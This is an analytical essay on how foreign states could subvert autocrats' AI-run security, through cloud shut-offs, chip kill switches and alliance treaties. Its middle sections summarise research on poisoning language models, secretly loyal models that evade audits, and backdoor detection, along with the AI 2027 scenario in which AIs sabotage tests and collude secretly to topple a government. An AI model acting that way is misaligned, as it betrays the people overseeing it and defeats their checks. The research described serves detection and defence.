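The shut-off doesn't seem to have done much damage. Anonymous Israeli officials said that the unit had expected it and had backed up the data. They had an obvious reason to play down the damage, but the Guardian's reporting, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, supports their account. The unit appeared to have moved the calls out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's first article, and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. The shut-off came seven weeks after that article, whereas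 a supplier that wanted to hurt a regime would give no warning and might wait until an uprising began.

Microsoft was publicly enforcing its terms of service, so its shut-off wasn't foreign subversion. But a government could order a company under its jurisdiction to cut off an enemy in the same way. Berger suggests American lawmakers could consider whether the federal government should have a say in such decisions by companies, and expects security agencies to avoid foreign suppliers if shut-offs become common.

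Many regimes could avoid relying on foreign companies' computers. Fewer than 600 hard drives of 20 terabytes each would hold 11,500 terabytes of data, although backups and a search system would take more equipment. Regimes could also run AI models themselves. A foreign company can cut off a police force that uses a model on the company's computers. But police who have their own copy of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can keep running it for as long as their machines work, and would lose only updates and technical help.

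### China's questions about the H20

Running a model on its own machines doesn't protect a regime if the manufacturer can switch the machines off. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export controls. The American government had let H20 sales to China resume about two weeks earlier. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator cited unnamed American experts who said Nvidia had the technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

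Beijing cited unnamed experts, which isn't technical evidence, but it had some reason to be suspicious. Reuters had reported that the American congressman Bill Foster wanted rules to track exported chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The bill he helped introduce that May, the Chip Security Act, was milder. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft avoided language suggesting mandatory kill switches and that it prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. Chinese officials could still worry that Congress would later go further.

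Within two weeks, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government or national security work. Beijing may also have wanted an excuse to push companies towards Chinese chips. Either way, the possibility of a backdoor made China less willing to use a chip it could legally buy.

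Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cites the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that gave the government access to users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it. Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing kill switches, but its argument is a good one. If the United States hid a switch in chips that everyone used, China might find it and turn off American data centres.

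Chip tracking is further along than shut-off. Foster said in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could build the tracking his bill called for, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's industry group had called such requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use software that verifies each chip's identity and location. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips. Customers know about it, and it doesn't shut chips off, but a record of where a regime keeps its chips would help anyone who wanted to bomb or sabotage them.

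A regime could block a remote shut-off command by keeping its chips off the internet. That wouldn't help with chips that stop working unless the supplier regularly renews their licences, but the buyer would soon notice that requirement. A hidden switch would probably work only once, because other buyers would then look for one in their own chips, so the state that controlled it would have good reason to save it for a war or a real chance to bring down the ruler.

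### Poisoned training data

An attacker without access to the chips may still be able to influence what a model learns. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of this text, which would make large models very hard to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), a team mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, planted backdoors in models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they report that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 were too few. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up only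 0.00016% of their training data.

This backdoor only made a model produce gibberish when a certain phrase appeared. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues poisoned a later stage of training, and the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. They also found that further training on clean data could weaken a backdoor.

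All of these models were much smaller than the leading ones of 2026, and it is easy to teach a model to produce gibberish. A foreign state would rather have a surveillance model that overlooked its agents and worked normally for everyone else, but that behavior would probably be harder to plant. Still, if a model read everyone's messages, many people could use a trigger phrase. If the phrase leaked during an uprising, protesters could put it in every message and make the system useless until engineers found the cause.

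### Secret loyalties

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, compares a secretly loyal AI, which would appear to serve its owner while working for somebody else, to a human spy. Because developers increasingly use AI to build AI, such a system could also make its successors secretly loyal, until one of them controlled military robots. Davidson and his co-authors think the leaders of AI projects are the most likely culprits, but they also mention foreign adversaries.

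Secret loyalties differ from open loyalty to one leader, which an AI-secured ruler would want from his systems but which makes secret loyalties harder for him to defend against. Forethought recommends that independent groups test the models, that several stakeholders have access to the best systems, and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. A democracy could do all this, but a dictator who did would be giving other people the means to remove him. He would probably rely on a few inspectors instead, and a foreign service could try to recruit them.

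Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built what they describe as the first test models with narrow secret loyalties. They trained versions of Qwen, a Chinese model, with up to 32 billion parameters, to favour one politician. When acting on a user's extreme views would help this politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. They did so in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger the behaviour, and almost never for any other politician. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

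Testers who could only question the models, and didn't know which politician the models served, found nothing. When they knew the politician's name, they succeeded between zero and 17% of the time, depending on the technique and the model. A ruler might have an advantage because he can guess which states and rivals would want to corrupt his AI, but even the right guess would usually not be enough.

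The experiment used small, deliberately built models, and talking people into violence is very different from controlling an army. A model with a broader loyalty, which could find its own ways to help a foreign state, would be more dangerous but probably harder to train. Still, the experiment suggests that talking to an AI is not a reliable way to find out whom it serves.

### Can inspectors find the tampering?

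Checking the training data worked much better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI rate samples of it, and the AI could pick out poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3% of the total, though less precisely than when they were common. A real attacker might poison a far smaller share. In the largest models that Souly and colleagues poisoned, the share was about 20,000 times smaller than that. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, there were roughly 155 million of them, and an inspector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would flag 155,000 clean documents along with the 250 poisoned ones. More rounds of checking would help, but a regime that downloads or buys a finished model usually doesn't get the training data, so it couldn't check it.

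The regime would have the weights, and research on inspecting them for backdoors is promising. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger phrase in 14 out of 14 ordinary backdoors without running the models. However, Khilar tested small models, and an attacker could defeat the method by training a model to evade it. The weights of models trained this way still contained traces of the trigger, so a better method might find it.

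Comparing a suspect model with another one also helps. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the researchers had it write at random was connected to the backdoor, and an inspector could easily have overlooked it. Scoring the texts with the help of a second model made that one stand out. It still didn't contain the backdoor's trigger, so an inspector would have learned only roughly where to look.

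Inspectors therefore have a reasonable chance of catching a careless attacker, or one who doesn't know their methods. It is less clear whether they could catch a foreign intelligence service that had studied the published research and practised on copies of the same model.

### How the Communist Party falls in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) imagines a different way for a regime's AI to become disloyal, in which the AI itself offers to betray the regime. In the more hopeful of the scenario's two endings, an American company called OpenBrain slows down to build AI that really does what its makers want. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, can't risk falling behind, so it uses a quick method that doesn't work.

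By mid-2028 both countries have AI far more capable than people. The Chinese system, DeepCent-2, advises the government and is part of the military. American diplomats say that it is probably only pretending to be loyal and offer to prove this if they can examine its weights. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse, but they agree to use older models to run some American-designed tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest that it may have sabotaged the tests, because it has been running security in China's data centres.

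DeepCent-2 then secretly approaches Safer-4, the American system. DeepCent-2 doesn't care about China, and wants computing power and resources to pursue its own research forever. The two AIs agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. DeepCent-2 will also let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few per cent more of those resources. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about a peace treaty.

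Neither AI trusts the other, so they design a third, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce their agreement regardless of later orders or retraining. They also design chips that can run only AI that complies with the treaty. The United States and China gradually replace their old chips, and each checks that the other is doing the same. Both governments think this will enforce the public treaty. It does, but it also enforces the AIs' secret one. The AIs don't need every chip to be replaced, because once most of the chips in both countries run the new AI, anyone who wanted to break the agreement would have to win a civil war first.

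In a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, large pro-democracy protests break out in China around 2030. The Communist Party tries to suppress them, but its own AI systems sabotage the effort. A bloodless coup, aided by drones, is followed by elections. Similar things happen in other countries, and much of the world ends up under a federal government that the United States controls in practice. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the scenario is a forecast, not a recommendation.

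This outcome is good for the protesters, but it would be very alarming for a ruler. The regime's AI has access to everything, and outsiders can now turn it against the regime, much as they might bribe an official. Unlike with an official, the regime can't deter it by threatening family in the country.

### What the scenario has to assume

The scenario needs all of the following:

- China gives an AI that it can't check enough control over the police, the army and data-centre security that no human force can step in when it disobeys.
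- The AI has goals of its own, hides them for years, and passes every test that its makers give it.
- It wants something that the United States can offer, and prefers a bargain to seizing power itself.
- The two AIs can negotiate without Chinese officials noticing.
- They can build an enforcement system that neither can cheat, while China's engineers don't discover its second purpose.
- China agrees to replace its chips with ones that an American AI helped to design.

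The H20 episode makes the last assumption look weakest. Suspicion alone led Beijing to discourage companies from using an American chip for security work, so Beijing would need a great deal of persuasion to accept a chip that could run only approved AI. The scenario accounts for this by having China's leaders take advice from DeepCent-2, which is better at persuasion than any human.

If the six assumptions were independent and each had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be about 12%. But they aren't independent, because a sufficiently capable and deceptive AI would make several of them more likely at once, so the actual chance could be higher.

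A foreign state that had planted a secret loyalty in a ruler's AI system could remove the ruler in a much simpler way. The system would only have to stop working, or obey somebody else, on the day the ruler ordered it to clear the streets. The foreign state wouldn't need the secret treaty, the third AI or the new chips, which serve mainly to let two AIs that don't trust each other make a deal.

### Testing, clean copies and AI defenders

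AI would probably be more trustworthy than the people it replaced. A ruler could put an AI through 10,000 simulated coups to see whether it joins them, which he couldn't do with his generals. If it betrayed him in 1% of simulations, running 500 would give him a better than 99% chance of seeing a betrayal at least once. This testing doesn't work if the betrayal depends on a secret phrase, or if the AI can tell a simulation from a real crisis. The ruler could make the simulations more realistic, but he would never know whether they were realistic enough to fool the AI.

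A ruler can restore a compromised AI, which he can't do with a general who has taken a bribe. Engineers can keep a master copy of the weights offline, regularly compare it with the copies in use, and replace any that have been altered. This is strong protection against anyone who breaks in after the system is running. It doesn't help if the master copy was already corrupt, because each restoration puts the corrupt model back.

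AI could also do much of the guarding, and separate models could check each other's work. An AI that reasons in text people can read would be easier to supervise. In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, this readable reasoning makes secret loyalties substantially harder to hide in the American systems. They also cite a theoretical paper, which they interpret as predicting that better AI will eventually favour cyber defence over attack.

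Even successful defences can slow AI development. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent has to test its datasets repeatedly for poisoned data. American cyberattacks and China's precautions against them slow China's progress by about 25% at the end of 2027 and 40% two months later. These numbers are guesses in a story, but a state under constant attack would probably develop AI more slowly.

### Whose AI is ahead?

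By late 2026 AI models had become very good at hacking. Attackers and defenders can both use them, so the outcome depends heavily on who has the better model. American companies had the best models, and the best ones that anyone could download were some months behind. An autocracy without a leading AI company would probably have to defend itself with a downloadable model, while American intelligence might have something better than any model on the market.

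Suppose the regime's AI is six months behind the attacker's. Each time the attacker gets a better model, it can find flaws that the regime's model will miss for six months, which gives it regular opportunities to break in. Israel reportedly had access to Tehran's cameras for years, so a regime whose AI constantly looked for intruders and removed them within six months would be much better defended than Iran was. But an intruder could still use that time to steal files, or wait for a moment when a few hours of control would be enough.

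Finding a backdoor or hidden loyalty in a model may take inspectors as capable as the people and AI that put it there. A regime can reduce its exposure to hackers by disconnecting its security AI from the internet and refusing updates, but the AI would then fall further behind each year. Updates can fix flaws, but they can also bring in poisoned data or a model with new loyalties. A ruler who was unsure of his supplier would have to keep choosing whether to replace AI he had tested with a newer, untested version.

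A large state that made its own chips, trained its own models and kept clean copies could probably make tampering difficult, as long as it could trust its engineers and key-holders. China is closer to this than any other autocracy. A smaller autocracy that bought its chips, models and updates from a single foreign supplier would be much more vulnerable, because the supplier's government could tamper at every stage and would know the system better than the buyer did.

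Even if a ruler found the tampering in time and switched the AI off, he would need police and soldiers to do its work until engineers had replaced it. To have enough of them ready, he would have to keep a force that could overthrow him.

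## What allies did for Venezuela and Iran in 2026

A ruler who fears both his machines and the soldiers he keeps in reserve might look abroad for protection. The governments of Maduro and Khamenei each signed a partnership treaty with Russia in 2025, and both had close ties with China. Neither Russia nor China used force to save them. Maduro's Cuban guards, the only foreigners known to have fought to prevent his capture, failed to stop it.

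### What the treaties promised

Vladimir Putin and Maduro signed their treaty in Moscow on 7 May 2025. The text in Gaceta Oficial's *Ley Aprobatoria del Tratado de Asociación Estratégica y Cooperación* (2025) commits the two countries to better defence ties and to cooperation on arms "con miras a reforzar la capacidad de defensa" (with a view to strengthening defence capability). It also covers sports federations and correcting the history of colonialism, but has no article on what either country would do if somebody attacked the other. Russia completed ratification on 27 October, according to TASS's *Russia-Venezuela strategic partnership agreement comes into force*, just over two months before the raid.

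Russia's treaty with Iran, signed in January 2025, goes further on security. Under the *Treaty on the Comprehensive Strategic Partnership* (Iran Watch, 2025), if one country suffers aggression, the other "shall not provide any military or other assistance to the aggressor". Neither may let anyone use its territory to threaten the other's stability. Their intelligence agencies "shall exchange information and experience", and the two governments will cooperate on public order and on managing their national parts of the internet.

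The Russian-Iranian partnership treaty doesn't oblige Russia to defend Iran, as Russia's deputy foreign minister told parliament in April 2025. Nicole Grajewski, a specialist on the two countries' relations, writes in Russia Matters' *In Iran's War, Russia Serves as Backstage Partner* (2026) that this suited Iran too, because it didn't want to have to send troops to Ukraine.

China had promised less. It called its relationship with Venezuela an "all-weather strategic partnership" and had signed a 25-year cooperation agreement with Iran in 2021, but neither was a defence pact. Its 2024 agreement with Caracas, published in Gaceta Oficial's *Ley Aprobatoria del Acuerdo entre el Gobierno de la República Bolivariana* (2024), protects investments.

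These agreements are between states, so they can outlive the rulers who made them. Delcy Rodríguez, Diosdado Cabello and the defence minister all countersigned the law approving the Russian treaty, so Russia could keep dealing with much the same people once Maduro was gone. Russia's foreign minister spoke to Rodríguez on the day of the raid. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Non-Response to US Actions in Venezuela Reveal a Kremlin Balancing Act* (2026) compares this with Syria, where Russia re-established its military presence under the government that replaced its ally Bashar al-Assad.

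### Weapons and guards for Maduro

In October 2025 Maduro's transport minister went to Moscow, reportedly with a letter asking for radars, air-defence systems and help repairing fighter jets. Later that month one Russian cargo plane landed in Caracas. CSIS's *The Geopolitics of Maduro’s Capture* notes that its cargo remains unconfirmed and that one plane couldn't have carried everything Maduro wanted. A senior Russian parliamentarian threatened to deploy nuclear-capable missiles in Venezuela, but the threat evidently didn't deter Washington.

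Venezuela already had Russian Buk and S-300 air-defence missiles, but they shot down none of the more than 150 American aircraft. CSIS attributes this partly to American jamming and anti-radar missiles, and partly to corruption, poor maintenance and years of coup-proofing. Some launchers stood uncamouflaged in the open, and the S-300s may not have been working.

Russia may have known that the attack was coming. CSIS cites a Wall Street Journal report that Moscow knew of an impending operation and didn't tell China, whose diplomats met Maduro in Caracas less than 24 hours before the raid. A Foreign Affairs essay, reposted on QOSHE as *Russia Is the World's Worst Patron* (2026), concludes that the Russians didn't warn Maduro either. The claim that Russia knew is unconfirmed, and Russia may not have known the date. Maduro already knew that an attack was possible, because thousands of American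 troops were nearby.

Cuba did much more. Its government confirmed that 32 officers from its army and interior ministry had died in combat or under bombing, according to Miami Herald's *Cuba says 32 of its ‘combatants’ were killed in U.S. raid*. President Miguel Díaz-Canel said they had been helping to protect Maduro and his wife at Venezuela's request. Cuba had previously denied having a military presence in Venezuela. According to Bloomberg Government's *Cubans Are ‘Scared and Nervous’ After US Attack Destroys Morale* (2026), Havana supplied bodyguards, operatives and analysts in exchange for cheap Venezuelan fuel that met about a third of the island's needs.

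Foreign guards are a clever answer to the guardianship dilemma. A Cuban bodyguard couldn't easily become president of Venezuela, and Cuba had a strong interest in keeping Maduro alive. But guards who can stop an ambitious colonel may not be able to stop special forces with air support. The Cubans don't seem to have stopped the CIA's informant either, although Marco Rubio, a hostile official who may have exaggerated their role, claimed that they controlled Maduro's whole internal security apparatus.

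After the raid, Maduro's partners mostly issued statements. Russia's foreign ministry called for his release, but DW reported that Putin was still silent three days later, and the Institute for the Study of War found no comment from him by mid-January. China and Russia supported Colombia's request for a UN Security Council meeting on 5 January, according to Security Council Report's *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). At the meeting, China's representative condemned "the unilateral, illegal, and bullying acts by the United States" (Wang, *UN Security Council holds emergency meeting as nations denounce US strikes*, 2026). The United States could have vetoed any resolution against itself.

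### What Russia and China did for Iran

Russia gave Iran more material help. *What Does War in the Middle East Mean for Russia–Iran Ties?* (Smagin, 2026) lists deliveries of trainer jets, several dozen armoured vehicles, sniper rifles and, in January 2026, attack helicopters. Grajewski reports that Russia also supplied jamming equipment in 2025. Iran had also signed contracts for up to 50 Su-35 fighters and at least 500 portable air-defence systems.

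Smagin argues that Russian equipment wouldn't enable the regime to withstand the United States and Israel, but might help it in an armed uprising or a civil war. Such help would be least valuable to a ruler protected by AI, whose own machines are supposed to deal with uprisings.

In June 2025 somebody asked Putin what Russia would do if the United States or Israel assassinated Khamenei. "I do not even want to discuss this possibility," he replied. After the assassination, he called it a "cynical violation of all norms of human morality and international law", according to QOSHE's *Why Russia Is Watching Iran Burn* (2026), and his government offered to mediate.

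The most important reported help came after Khamenei's death. Three anonymous officials told the Washington Post that Russia had been giving Iran the locations of American warships and aircraft since the war began, in what one called "a pretty comprehensive effort". The Post's article, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), says the extent of the help was unclear and the Kremlin declined to comment. American officials then gave RFE/RL a similar account (*US Officials Confirm Russia Providing Targeting Intelligence To Iran*), but they may have been relying on the same intelligence. Two of the Post's sources said China didn't appear to be helping, according to Ukrinform's *Russia provides Iran with intelligence for attacks on US forces*.

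This intelligence could help Iran hit back, but it couldn't have saved a ruler who died in the first strikes. None of these accounts describes a Russian warning before 28 February.

Grajewski gives practical reasons why Russia didn't do more. Iran needed the same missiles and interceptors that Russia was using up in Ukraine, and a new air-defence system takes months to integrate because it needs trained crews, software and spare parts. Russia's interests also differed from Iran's. A long war would raise the price of Russian oil and use up American interceptors that might otherwise go to Ukraine. Russia Matters' *Russia Analytical Report, March 9–16, 2026* (2026) summarises an argument by Grajewski and two co-authors that lasting damage to the Gulf's energy infrastructure could make Russian oil and gas "indispensable". Moscow therefore had more reason to help Iran hold out than to help it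 end the war quickly.

Russia and China's support for Iran at the United Nations varied. On 11 March the Security Council condemned Iran's attacks on its Arab neighbours by 13 votes to none, with Russia and China abstaining rather than using their vetoes, as Mishra (2026) reports in *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails*. A Russian draft urging all sides to stop fighting got only four votes. On 7 April both countries vetoed a resolution aimed at reopening the Strait of Hormuz, according to PBS's *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution* (2026). Iran expressed its "appreciation", The Maritime Executive's *Russia and China Veto UN Security Council Resolution on Hormuz Security* (2026) reports.

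The evidence of economic rescue is even weaker. Smagin reported in early March that Russian companies had halted grain exports to Iran during the fighting, and that Tehran would have to find a way to pay before exports resumed. He expected Moscow to use food and weapons to gain political influence over a weakened Iran.

### North Korea's stronger treaty

Russia has made a firmer defense commitment to North Korea than to Iran. Under Article 4 of Russia's 2024 treaty with North Korea, if an armed invasion puts either country in a state of war, the other "shall immediately provide military and other assistance" (Davenport 2024, *North Korea, Russia Strengthen Military Ties*). Russia's treaty with Iran contains no such allied commitment, according to OSW's *A new Russian-Iranian treaty* (2025).

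Even this promise only covers help that complies with both countries' laws and with the UN Charter's article on self-defence, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia and North Korea ink historic deal. What are the ramifications?*. Article 4 also doesn't mention coups, so a foreign power that worked entirely through disloyal generals might never trigger it.

If Venezuela had had the same clause, Russia could have argued about whether a raid lasting a few hours was an "armed invasion", and the Americans would have taken Maduro before it decided. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that a state may use force in another's defence only if the attacked state asks for help. Once the Americans had Maduro, Rodríguez was the person in a position to ask, and she was about to start cooperating with them.

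The treaty's wording therefore probably matters less than North Korea's nuclear weapons and the troops it has sent to fight for Russia. North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, so its leader's survival is weak evidence that Russia's promise protects him. The troops give Moscow a reason to return the favour and to worry about losing a useful ally. Iran deliberately avoided a bargain in which each country would fight for the other.

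Allied troops at the target can deter an attack if the attacker fears the country that sent them. Cuban guards died in the American raid on Maduro, but Cuba had no way to retaliate seriously against the United States. Russia has nuclear weapons, so an American planner might have thought much harder about a raid that was likely to kill dozens of Russian guards. But having Russians elsewhere in the country probably isn't enough. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the Kremlin didn't treat the Russian assets in Venezuela as a reason to intervene.

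Three treaties are too few to distinguish between these explanations. Russia's nuclear weapons didn't protect its partners in Venezuela and Iran, but no treaty obliged Russia to use them, and Russia hadn't credibly threatened to.

### A promise, a warning or a rescue

A mutual guarantee is an agreement between rulers not to subvert one another, to warn one another of plots, or to rescue one another. These three commitments differ greatly in how much an ally must do to keep them and in what they could have prevented in 2026.

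Russia's treaty with Iran has rules on hostile actions and the use of territory that come close to a promise not to subvert Iran. As far as anyone knows, Russia kept this promise. The promise didn't stop the American and Israeli attack, because neither country had signed the treaty. The rule on territory could be more useful in a treaty with a neighbour that hosts American forces, since an attacker might need that neighbour's airfields.

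A warning could have stopped either operation from reaching its target, because Maduro could have slept somewhere else and Khamenei could have gone to one of his bunkers. Russia's treaty with Iran provided for sharing intelligence, so a warning was the most useful help Khamenei could reasonably have hoped for from Moscow. Russia's treaty with Venezuela contained no specific promise to warn Maduro of an attack.

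But the ally has to learn the date of the attack, decide to share it and get the message through in time. If it knows only that an attack will come within two months, the ruler has to hide for two months, and the attacker can wait. Sharing the date may also expose the ally's source or lose it the attacker's goodwill. The Institute for the Study of War thinks that Putin kept quiet about Venezuela because he wanted concessions from Trump over Ukraine. If he wouldn't risk those concessions by making a speech, he is unlikely to risk them by revealing an American military secret.

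Relying on an ally for warnings about disloyal insiders carries a different danger. To discover that a minister is talking to the CIA, the ally's intelligence service may need informants in the ruler's circle or access to his surveillance systems. It could use the same access to blackmail his ministers or choose his successor.

Neither treaty offered rescue by force. In both cases, a force that set out after the attack began would have arrived far too late, so a promise of rescue could have helped only if it deterred the attack or if strong enough forces were already in place. Rescue has a better chance against a slower threat, such as a civil war. Russian air power helped save Assad after 2015. But when rebels advanced again in late 2024, Russia was busy in Ukraine and let him fall, although it still had bases in Syria. Assad had better grounds than Maduro for expecting help, because Russia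 had saved him before.

### Worthless guarantees, or guarantees that weren't firm enough

Several analysts think Russia's conduct has shown it to be an unreliable ally. CSIS calls it a "fair-weather friend". Sabanadze (2026), in *Venezuela shows Russia has lost the initiative in Trump’s global order*, argues that Moscow put the war in Ukraine ahead of its commitments to Venezuela, Syria and Iran. On this reading, other autocrats should expect little more from Russia than condemnations and perhaps a veto, and should spend their money on other forms of protection.

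Grajewski disagrees that Russia abandoned Iran, because the relationship "never contemplated rescue". It was meant to make Iran harder to attack and help the regime withstand the damage, and she thinks it roughly did that. If she is right, the events of 2026 are poor evidence about real defence guarantees, since neither ruler had one. Another ruler could reasonably conclude that he needs a firmer promise, including foreign troops near his palace and a clear commitment to retaliate. Smagin thinks the war could leave Iran's regime more dependent on Moscow than ever, because it has few other partners.

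The evidence seems to favour the second reading on what rulers will want, but the first is a better guide to what they can get. Russia could have offered Venezuela and Iran a defence clause in 2025, as it had offered North Korea a year earlier, but it didn't. According to CSIS, Putin had reportedly offered during Trump's first term to stop backing Maduro if Washington stopped backing Ukraine. To get a firmer promise, a ruler would probably have to give his patron something it needed as badly as Russia needed soldiers. He would also have to let in a strong foreign force, which would bring back the guardianship dilemma.

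## Whether mutual guarantees would be worth their cost to rulers

A promise from Washington to leave them alone would have done more for Maduro and Khamenei than any treaty with Moscow. Allies can warn or rescue a ruler, but only the states that want him gone can promise not to subvert him. How much their promise would help depends on which remaining vulnerability worries him.

| Vulnerability | Who could exploit it | Would a rival's promise reduce it? |
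|---|---|---|
| Elite split | Ambitious commanders and ministers, with or without foreign help | Partly. The rival can stop encouraging plotters, but it can't prevent a purely domestic split. |
| Compromised enforcement infrastructure | Foreign hackers, suppliers, exiles and the regime's own engineers | Partly. The promise helps most if the rival supplies the chips or AI models. |
| Succession | Heirs, factions, and foreign states that back one of them or kill the ruler | A little. The rival can promise not to kill him or choose his successor, but he will still die. |
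| Economic pressure | States that control his trade, finance or chip supply | Yes, if the rival is one of those states. |
| Secret contact with insiders | Foreign intelligence services | Yes, because the rival can stop recruiting, though other services may continue. |

A ruler can easily check some of these promises. He will know the same day if a rival announces new sanctions, and his importers will tell him if the chips stop arriving. But he may never learn that the rival has recruited one of his bodyguards. A promise not to recruit his people could help him most, because a rival has almost complete control over its own recruiting, but it would also be the hardest to check.

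### When a pact would keep a ruler in power longer

A simple model can show when such a promise is worth having. Let *d* be the chance each year that domestic causes remove the ruler, and *f* the chance that a foreign power does. If these risks are small and constant, he can expect to rule for about 1/(*d* + *f*) years. A guarantee removes a share *c* of the foreign risk. It also adds some risk, *v*, because inspectors and shared systems give outsiders a closer look at his security. His yearly risk becomes *d* + (1 − *c*)*f* + *v*, so the pact lengthens his rule only if

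*cf* > *v*.

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose *d* is 1%, *f* is 2%, *c* is one half and *v* is 0.3%. The pact cuts the ruler's yearly risk from 3% to 2.3% and lengthens his expected rule from about 33 years to 43. If AI has already cut *f* to 0.4%, the same pact raises his risk from 1.4% to 1.5% and shortens his expected rule from about 71 years to 67. With these values of *c* and *v*, he should sign only if his foreign risk is above 0.6% a year.

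Domestic risk doesn't appear in the condition, but it affects how many years of rule the pact adds. If AI cut *d* to 0.1% and left *f* at 2%, the pact would raise expected rule from about 48 years to 71, a gain of 24 years instead of 10. An AI-secured ruler might therefore want a guarantee either more or less than today's autocrats do, depending on whether AI protects him from foreigners as well as from his own people.

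A mutual promise also requires the ruler to give up subverting his rival. His agents in the rival's government may warn him of attacks, and they let him threaten to retaliate. If losing them adds *s* to his yearly risk, he gains from the promise only when *cf* > *v* + *s*. In the first example, he should refuse if *s* is more than 0.7 percentage points. He may also want to subvert the rival for reasons other than his own safety, such as gaining territory or oil.

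Two rulers will often value the same pact differently. If one faces a 2% risk from foreign powers and the other 0.2%, a pact that halves both risks gives the first ruler a reduction of one percentage point and the second only a tenth of a point, though the second must still accept inspections. The first ruler would have to offer something else, perhaps cheap oil or a concession on a border. The states best at subversion probably need such a pact least, so they would demand the most in return.

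Rulers could avoid the added exposure by signing a promise without inspections, but *c* would then fall too. Suppose an uninspected promise removes only a tenth of the foreign risk. The ruler whose *f* is 2% would gain 0.2 points, much less than the 0.7 points he gains from the inspected pact. The ruler whose *f* is 0.4% would gain 0.04 points, or about two extra years, whereas inspections would shorten his rule. Rulers whose AI already protects them well from foreigners might therefore prefer promises without inspections.

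### Why a promise may stop very little

The share *c* depends on how much of the foreign danger comes from the state that signs and how much of that state's activity the promise stops. If that state accounts for 60% of the danger and the promise stops half of what it would have done, *c* is 30%. States that haven't signed can carry on, and one that has signed can help them. In the strike on Khamenei, the CIA reportedly supplied the human source and Israel supplied the jets. A promise from only the United States or only Israel might have changed who did what without saving him.

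A signatory also has to expect to lose more than it gains by breaking its word. If a successful operation is worth *B* to a rival, exposure would bring a penalty of *P*, and the chance of exposure is *q*, the rival keeps its promise only if *qP* > *B*. With a 10% chance of exposure, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain. And if the operation succeeds, the ruler who would have imposed the penalty is dead or in prison. His successor may work with the rival, as Delcy Rodríguez began working with the government that had seized her predecessor.

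Rulers would also suspect breaches that hadn't happened. The hackers who broke into Belarus's police files were exiles, but Lukashenko could easily have blamed a foreign state. If such false alarms occurred in one year out of ten, a pact that either side would abandon at the first suspicion would last ten years on average, even if both sides kept their word. If both sides waited for proof instead, they would let most real breaches pass. A third state that disliked the pact could try to break it up by forging evidence.

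It isn't clear what a mutual guarantee should forbid. Washington's contacts with the Rodríguez siblings seem to have mixed routine business with talk of what would follow Maduro. A rule against all private contact with another ruler's ministers would make diplomacy nearly impossible, but a narrower rule against discussing his removal would be hard to verify, because those conversations are private.

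### The Soviet pledge of 1933

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote a very thorough promise of this kind in the 1933 letters that established diplomatic relations between them, *Communications between the President Franklin D. Roosevelt and Maxim Litvinov*. Litvinov, the Soviet foreign minister, promised that his government would refrain from "any act overt or covert" that might harm America's order or security. It would also restrain every organisation it controlled, directly or indirectly, or helped to fund, and wouldn't allow any group on its territory that aimed to overthrow the American political or social order.

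Roosevelt promised the same in return, but only within the limits of the US Constitution and US law. He presumably needed this exception because he couldn't silence private citizens who wanted the Soviet government gone. Any democracy that signed a guarantee today would have the same problem with newspapers, churches and exile groups.

The trouble came from the Communist International, or Comintern, a Moscow-based organisation of communist parties from many countries. Its executive committee met in December 1933, within weeks of the pledge, with American delegates taking part, and adopted a programme binding on all member parties. In January it sent a radio message urging the American party's newspaper to become an organiser of "the workers' struggle". The State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Bullitt)* lists these and other incidents as violations.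 Most of the department's evidence came from the communists' own publications.

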